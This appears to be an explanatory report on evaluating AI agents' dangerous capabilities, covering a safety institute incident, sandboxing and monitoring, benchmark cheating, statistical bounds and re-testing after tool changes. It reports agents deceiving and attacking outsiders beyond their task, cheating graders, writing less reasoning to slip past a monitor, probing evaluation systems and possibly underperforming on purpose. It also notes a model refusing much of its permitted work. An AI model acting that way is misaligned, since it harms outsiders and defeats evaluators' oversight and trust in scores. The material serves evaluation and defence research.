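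The agents used access that the institute had deliberately given them, and none of them broke out of a sandbox. The incident was therefore a failure in deciding what access to grant.

AISI first attributes the behavior to the agents' persistence in pursuing a difficult goal. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. Agents in some other runs behaved the same way even though they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or use the internet against outsiders. AISI had thought that such instructions might be unnecessary for models with alignment training.

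The institute also accepts that it had weighed the risks of internet access for earlier models and did not reassess them quickly enough as models improved. Its general security monitoring caught the unusual traffic, but the institute had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. The actions had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert.

AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. It is giving its cyber ranges the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way. Requiring a justification is probably the most useful of these changes because it makes evaluators say what the access is for.

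The incident also weakens one argument for relying on tests with restricted tools. METR reasoned in 2025 that benchmarks were unlikely to understate what agents could do in messy real conditions. The agents' attempts in July show that a capable agent may use people and public services in ways that a closed software task would never reveal. Most of those attempts failed, so they don't refute METR's reasoning.

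### Realistic tools and outsiders' safety

A real attacker can look things up, download programs and contact people, so an agent that can do none of these may get a misleadingly low score. But an agent that can do all of them may target people who never agreed to take part in the test. An accident would harm whoever the agent happened to reach, even though the more accurate score benefits the public as a whole.

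The conflict is unavoidable only in tests that depend on live services or human responses. AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, but a local copy of the necessary software might have served that purpose without letting an agent contact anyone. Evaluators can often supply saved copies of documentation in the same way.

An offline test with a good supply of software is the safest option, and it also stops agents from looking up answers. Its score is best read as a lower bound on what an attacker with internet access could do. The gap is larger if the evaluators left out something useful. If an agent fails because a program is missing, they can add it and repeat the run, but they may not notice that the agent would have found a better plan on a website.

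An allowlist lets the agent reach only approved addresses. This keeps the test more realistic, but an approved service may allow more than the evaluator intended. The agents in AISI's test used GitHub, a code-sharing site where users can publish and send messages as well as download. Approving the whole site for downloads also allows those other uses, so the controls need to limit actions as well as addresses. Even then, an agent might attack the software that enforces the list. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, Astra got past one of the three network filters it faced.

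A blocked request doesn't show whether the attempt would have worked, so an evaluator should report blocked attempts separately instead of counting them as ordinary failures.

Testing an agent on simulated services poses no risk to outsiders if the agent cannot reach a real network. After the July incident, AISI built such a test for Astra, in which other language models produced the results of every tool call. The test gave Astra a hard cyber task and what looked like internet access left on by accident. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

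This comparison measures propensity, and it suggests that one clear sentence in the prompt is an easy precaution. An evaluator can use one in a capability test to protect outsiders, but should not take the resulting good behaviour as evidence that the agent would fail if asked to attack.

The simulation also introduces error. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the 12% figure would be much weaker evidence about real situations. AISI is running further experiments on this. The error could make the figure too high or too low, because an agent that suspects a test may also behave better than usual.

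OpenAI has measured how convincing its simulated tools are. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with a language model supplying the tool results, then had another model pick the real run from each pair. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Part of that difference may be due to the choice of model, since several models had produced the original runs.

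Simulated people and services also make capability harder to measure, because the score depends partly on the simulator. A language model playing a system administrator might give in to a request that a real administrator would refuse, or refuse one that a tired employee would accept. An isolated copy of real software, like the browser that Astra attacked, avoids this problem because it responds as the software would elsewhere.

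Live monitoring leaves the agent's access intact until the agent does something out of bounds. This distorts the measurement least when interventions are rare, but it is unclear how to score the runs that the monitor stops. Suppose that in 100 runs the agent succeeds in 30 and fails in 60, and the monitor stops the other 10. Without intervention, the success rate would have been between 30% and 40%. Dropping the stopped runs gives 33%, which is justified only if they would have succeeded as often as the rest. That may well be false, since an agent that breaks the rules could be closer to succeeding.

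A monitor also has to act before harm is done, because stopping a run does not retrieve a message the agent has already sent. If an action cannot be undone, the software should hold the request until a person or another program approves it, though this slows the agent down.

Monitoring can also change an agent's behaviour. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor could read its reasoning but not its actions, Astra wrote less reasoning while attacking a planted target, and the monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that could also see the actions caught them all. AISI intends to use summaries of the model's reasoning to monitor its cyber evaluations, but in its tests of Astra, up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated runs. Until the summaries are more complete, monitors for such tests will need to rely mainly on the log of tool calls.

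## From test scores to a claim about a deployed agent

An evaluator has to correct a test score before using it to make a claim about a deployed agent. Agents can inflate the score by using tools to look up answers or trick the grader, while broken tools and unsolvable tasks lower it.

How evaluators correct for cheating can greatly change a test's result. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating runs as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours at a 50% success rate. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of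 these figures robust.

Counting a run as a failure because the agent cheated can understate its ability, since it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the agent with a skill it may lack. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It is better to close the shortcut and run the task again, if the evaluator has time.

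### How shortcuts inflate a score

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a shortcut being available, an agent using it and the score rising as a result. If an agent reads a hidden answer file but the file has no effect on its answer, the score is still valid. A faulty grader can also inflate a score when the agent hasn't cheated, for example by giving credit for an empty file.

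Shao and colleagues measure how much a shortcut inflates an agent's score as *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended), the agent's score with the shortcut minus its score on the same task without it. If an agent solves 80% of a set of tasks when it can reach the published solutions and 55% when it can't, the inflation is 25 percentage points. They audited 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and found inflation of 0.45 to 1.00, where full credit is 1.00. They could calculate it only where they had a score without the shortcut, so these figures don't describe a typical benchmark.

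A patch that blocks one exploit may not close every route to the same information. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) repaired tasks in which agents had found protected information. One patch stopped the recorded exploit when the researchers replayed it, but the same information was still available another way, so they ran new attempts after each repair. With the final patches, no agent reached the protected information, and the reviewers judged every pass legitimate.

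An agent can also take a shortcut by relying on what it remembers about the software. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, built a benchmark of 132 real security flaws and disguised the names of the affected software. On 20 of the flaws, agents succeeded in 21.25% of attempts with the names disguised and 40.83% with them restored. Which score to use depends on the claim. The higher one is relevant to attacks on well-known software, because the attacker will know its name, while the lower one is a better guide for software that nobody has written about.

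### Reviewing transcripts

Evaluators look for shortcuts in transcripts, which are logs of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an AI monitor reviewed runs in which models had to find a hidden string by hacking a simulated system. All five models sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Common methods were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the task and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

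These figures count attempts, many of which may have failed. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), instead counted runs that succeeded because of cheating. *OWE-Bench*, a test of long engineering tasks, has also published a review of all its runs.

| Review | What the reviewers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, five models | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 7.8% to 14.1% |
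| Hamin and Edelman, three benchmarks | Runs that succeeded through cheating | 0.1% to 4.8% |
| Luo and colleagues, SWE-Bench Pro | Passed tasks with a confirmed case of cheating | 0% to 73% |
| *OWE-Bench* (2026), 14 models | Runs with an attempt to cheat | 1.3% |

Luo and colleagues' figures are high partly because they looked only at tasks that agents had passed, and counted a task as cheated if an agent cheated in even one run. The 73% rate was for Claude Fable 5, compared with 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra, although the set-ups were not identical. Fable 5.1 also passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. Comparing only the pass counts might have made the newer model seem less able.

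In *OWE-Bench*, cheating hardly affected the results. The grader used its own clean copy of the source code, so tampering never raised a score. Eight attempts to cheat by other means earned some credit, but removing that credit lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. Evaluators can therefore avoid much of this correction by isolating the grader properly.

Reading every transcript by hand is often impractical. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that gives three AI reviewers the transcript, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reports cases where the average rating is at least 5. Luo and colleagues add a second AI judge that tries to overturn the first one's decision.

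People do not always agree on what counts as cheating either. Two members of Luo's team labelled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or deliberately unearned. They agreed on 31, and one of them was consistently stricter. The AI judges matched the people on all 31, but this does not show how well they handle the eight disputed runs. Evaluators should publish the rule they used and, if possible, the score under a stricter and a looser reading.

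Asking the agent is not a reliable substitute for reading the log. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked about it. Their written reasoning was also incomplete. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

Another method is to set tasks that no agent can pass honestly, so that every pass is evidence of cheating. NIST reports that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built such versions of common benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in most cases. This method shows how readily a model cheats when it cannot pass honestly, but not how much cheating inflates its ordinary scores.

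In *CheatBench* (2026), reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. Users seldom include such reminders, so a test that includes them may understate how often a deployed agent would cheat.

### Failures caused by the test

Transcript review can also raise a score. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They judged 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) wrong. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task but the checker rejected its work, and in seven the task was broken. In one task, the agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery information. In another, it hit a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA.

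The 95% interval for the overall error rate is 10.4% to 22.0%. The rate varied by benchmark, and Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures from WorkArena, whose checker inspects records in the workplace software. They did not examine successes, so we can't tell from their results whether the benchmarks' overall scores were too low.

Refusals can lower a score even when nothing is wrong with the task. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviews 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. One model refused to engage in about 30% of its runs. It used the tool for submitting answers to send apologies, and called that tool 60,000 times in 710 runs. A count of tool calls alone would have made the model look active. AISI could not tell whether the model could solve tasks it had not attempted.

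When an agent scores zero over many runs, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises checking for a broken task or grader before concluding that the model is incapable. An evaluator can do this by running a known correct solution through the same tools and grader. If that solution also fails, the agent's score is not evidence that the model is incapable.

### Shortcuts that show a different skill

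An agent that fails to demonstrate the tested skill may still demonstrate another one. In some of CAISI's tests, agents were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server but instead crashed it with a generic denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a server or otherwise makes it unavailable. Such a run is evidence that the agent could take the server offline, which may be all that some attackers want, but not that it could have exploited the flaw.

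AISI's most striking case came from a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems. Recording the run only as a failure, or excluding it because the task was broken, would have left out the most important result of the test.

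The evaluator should score the tested skill separately and add any other skills the agent showed to the inventory of affordances. Whether those other skills matter depends on what the deployed agent can access.

### What successes and failures prove

A corrected success gives a lower bound on what the agent can do, but the success rate could still be very low. If one of 60 independent runs succeeds, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that the rate is above about 0.09%.

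Failures can give an upper bound, but only on the success rate. Suppose an agent fails in all 60 runs of a task. If the runs are independent and each has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of 60 failures is (1 − *p*)^60. The evaluator then finds the value of *p* at which this result would have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05

If an agent fails 60 times in a row, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below about 4.9%. At any higher rate, a run of 60 failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

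When the number of runs *n* is reasonably large, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. It works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. A bound of 1% therefore requires about 300 runs, and a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000.

The bound applies only to the agent, task and tool set in the test. It also assumes that the agent tried and that the grader worked. If the agent refused in 18 of the 60 runs, only 42 are informative, and the bound on its success rate when it tries rises to about 7%. Grading errors are worse, since one missed success invalidates a bound based on zero successes. If 10.7% of the recorded failures were really successes, as in Dong and colleagues' sample, the 60 failures would contain about six successes. That share would probably be much lower for an agent that rarely succeeds, but the evaluator should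 still check the failures before using the rule.

### Repeated use, shared state and better elicitation

A 5% bound still allows a great deal of harm if people use the agent often. In 10,000 attempts, a 5% success rate would produce about 500 successes. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number of successes is no more than one, an evaluator would need about 30,000 test runs without a success. That many runs may be practical when each takes a few seconds, but not when each takes a day.

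Shared state makes the test runs less informative. Suppose an evaluator splits the 60 runs into six batches, and the ten agents in each batch read the same notes. If the notes completely determine whether a batch succeeds, the test contains only six independent observations, and the bound rises from 5% to 39%. The same problem can arise when every run uses the same website and that website is down.

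Persistent state can also make the deployed agent more capable than the tested one, because the deployed agent may keep what it learns from a success. An evaluator can allow for this by testing some agents with notes from earlier runs, including notes that contain part of a solution.

Better elicitation can turn failures into successes. Yang and colleagues gave agents more time and money on 20 difficult tasks, and eight of 160 attempts succeeded. They present this as a small gain, but each success is a counterexample to any claim that the agents couldn't find these flaws. The larger budget may not explain all eight successes, because four came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had not taken part in the main test. The results also list 21 attempts as blocked, including all 20 by GPT-6 Astra. Excluding these, eight of 139 attempts succeeded.

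### Safety margins

Developers usually want to claim more than that an agent failed a particular test. One way to support a broader claim is to set a safety margin, which means acting before a score reaches the level considered dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice makes this a commitment. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the margin to allow for improvements after the assessment, weak elicitation and safeguards that someone might get around. The code doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

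A developer could base the margin on the rate of progress. Suppose that a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous, that time horizons double every four months and that the next full test is six months away. The agent's time horizon could grow by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, before that test, so it would have to be below about 14 hours now to stay under 40 hours.

The uncertainty in the score can easily exceed the margin. With this invented threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass on METR's main estimate of 11.3 hours. But the 95% interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the model might already have reached the dangerous level. Applying the margin to the upper end of the interval would be safer, but a developer with a noisy test might then never be able to release anything.

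Using a margin also assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly. This may be reasonable for small improvements to a scaffold, but a new tool can supply the one thing an agent lacked. An agent that can't send messages scores zero on every task that requires sending them, and could score close to 100% as soon as it gets email. No margin based on its earlier score would have allowed for that, so the developer has to consider the possible additions one by one.

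### Standing in for the strongest adversary

Evaluators can also argue by substitution. They identify the most capable person or group likely to misuse the agent, then assemble a test team with at least as much skill, time, money and access. If the team can't cause the harm, the evaluators conclude that the real adversary probably couldn't either. The EU code's standard of matching the relevant misusers relies on this idea.

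The strength of the argument depends on the comparison between the two groups. For protecting models from theft, the code describes one kind of adversary as equivalent to about ten experienced security professionals working for several months with up to €1 million and an established infrastructure for attacks. Matching that group in a capability test would cost far more than the roughly $500 an individual attacker might spend.

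A single team may also be a poor substitute for many weaker attackers. A thousand amateurs will try many ideas that ten experts dismiss, and only one has to work. The test team has some advantages, such as direct access to the developer's engineers and versions of the model without safeguards. But it should record which ideas it tried, so others can judge what it overlooked.

If the model itself might perform below its ability, evaluators need a substitute for the model too. They can train a copy to perform the dangerous task as well as possible and treat its score as an upper limit for the original. This works only if the training removes the underperformance. The training may not do so if the model underperforms only on a few tasks that the training examples don't cover.

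Even a perfect substitution is valid only for a limited time, because attackers will have better scaffolds next year. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict access if the result changes. But once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't take it back. Evaluators would have to bound what anyone might achieve with it for as long as copies exist, including with tools and training methods not yet invented, and no test team can represent that adversary. A developer can still argue that releasing the weights adds little to what people can already do with other models, but that argument requires different evidence.

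Closed models have a milder version of this problem when users can connect their own tools. The test team uses the tools available at the time of testing, while an attacker can wait for a more useful one. The developer can at least observe which tools people connect and block a combination that turns out to be dangerous.

### When a result expires

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, scaffold, tools and permissions. When one of these changes, the evaluator has to decide which parts of the result still hold.

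| Change | How it can invalidate the result | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | It supplies something that an existing tool needed | New chains that lead to a harmful outcome |
| Wider permission | A call that the software used to block now succeeds | Runs that ended in a blocked call |
| New model | Its skills and its inclinations may both differ | Elicitation and the main tests, from the beginning |
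| New scaffold | Memory, retries or a larger budget make longer chains practical | The longest tasks, at the new budget |

Adding a tool mainly weakens claims based on an agent's failure in a test. An agent that could already send data out of the company can normally still do so after it gains a calculator, but one that failed may now succeed. Removing a tool can instead make an earlier success irrelevant, because the agent may no longer be able to repeat it.

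The EU code treats several of these changes as reasons to update a provider's report to regulators. Its examples include further training, more computation at run time and "access to additional tools". If the provider makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. Providers must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A company that only adds a browser to its own office assistant will usually fall outside the code and have to set its own rules.

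### Auditing changes in affordances

Sharkey and colleagues proposed in 2023 auditing any decision to expand an AI system's affordances. The amount of auditing would grow with the system's absolute capabilities and with its affordances. A developer would release a system in stages, for example to trusted researchers and then to the public, with a new audit before each stage. Even a change to the system prompt could require another audit if it altered what the system could do.

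The proposal rightly puts the check at the point when someone grants access, because that person can delay the decision. A test tied to the release of a new model would miss an old model that gains access to a bank account.

One objection is that tool sets change too often to test every change. Suppose an agent uses ten servers and each one changes its tools once a month. That makes 120 changes a year, and if a full evaluation takes two weeks, testing them all would take nearly five years. A company that had to wait for every test would stop updating its software, even to fix security flaws.

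This objection applies to full re-testing after every change, but not to a quick check. The EU code allows "lighter-touch" evaluations at set trigger points, which can include a change in affordances. A worrying result leads to a fuller assessment. For an agent with narrow tools, the quick check could be to update the map automatically. If the new tool creates a path to any outcome on a list of serious harms, evaluators test that path. Otherwise, the company can go ahead.

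Companies can also reduce the number of changes that need checking. They can use fixed versions of their servers and approve updates in batches. Or they can test the agent once with every tool it might receive over the next six months, then grant any subset without another full test. The second method can underestimate what the agent can do with a subset, because an agent can do worse when it has too many tools to choose from. Testing a few likely subsets as well would help.

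None of these methods works well for a browser, because the services it can reach change every day while the agent's tool list stays the same. For open-ended tools, a company has to re-test regularly and limit what the agent can do through them.

### A worked report

Suppose a company has an AI office assistant that can use a staff directory and an internal calendar and run code in a closed sandbox, and the company wants to give it a browser. The calendar includes employees' medical appointments and confidential meetings, so the evaluators ask whether the assistant could send calendar entries to an outside website without an employee's approval. The figures in this example are invented.

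Under the first proposal, the browser can open any public page but needs approval to submit a form. The evaluators' map shows a gap in this rule. Opening a page sends its full web address to the site, so the agent could send a calendar entry by putting it in the address, without submitting a form. In 80 exploration runs on ordinary tasks, the agent did this twice, apparently by accident, when it looked up directions to a meeting and included the reason for the visit in its search.

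The evaluators then explain the route to the agent and ask it to send a fake calendar entry to a server they control. The grader records 41 successes in 60 runs. After reading the transcripts, they reclassify three successes as failures because the server had accepted a blank entry, and discard two failures because the server was offline. The corrected score is 38 out of 58, or 66%.

This is clear evidence of the ability, so the company changes the grant before deployment. Software the agent can't control now holds every request to a site not on an approved list until an employee allows it. The evaluators repeat the tests and record no successes in 60 runs. They exclude four runs in which the agent refused and two in which the software crashed, leaving 54 valid attempts. The table shows their final report.

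| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | Exact versions of the model, scaffold and tools; 5 million tokens per run; memory cleared after each run |
| Nominal grant | Staff directory; internal calendar (read and write); code in a closed sandbox; browser limited to 12 sites unless an employee approves another |
| Mapped chains | Calendar to web address; calendar to code to web address; web page to calendar invitation |
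| Exploration | Without the site list, two disclosures in 80 runs; with it, none in 80 runs, but three blocked requests |
| Elicited score | Without the site list, 38 of 58; with it, 0 of 54 |
| Bound | Success rate below about 5.6% per attempt, with 95% confidence |
| Not tested | Disclosures to the 12 approved sites; misleading requests for approval; agents that keep their memory |
| Re-test conditions | Any new tool or approved site; wider calendar access; memory between runs; a new model or scaffold; any disclosure in use; otherwise every six months |

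The report would not justify telling employees that the agent can't leak their calendars. At a success rate of 5.6%, someone who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluators could reduce the bound to 1% with about 300 valid runs, but the company might get more protection for its money by having the software check approved requests for calendar data.

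The three blocked requests show that the agent still tries to send calendar details during ordinary work and that the site list stops it. If employees start approving requests without reading them, the agent could begin to leak data even though its tools, model and scaffold are the same as in the test.

The result could also become outdated even if the company changes nothing. Suppose the calendar's supplier adds public booking pages, which anyone on the internet can read. The agent might then be able to use the calendar to publish a private appointment, without going through the browser or the site list. The company would have to compare the calendar's current functions with those in the report to discover that the 5.6% bound no longer applies.
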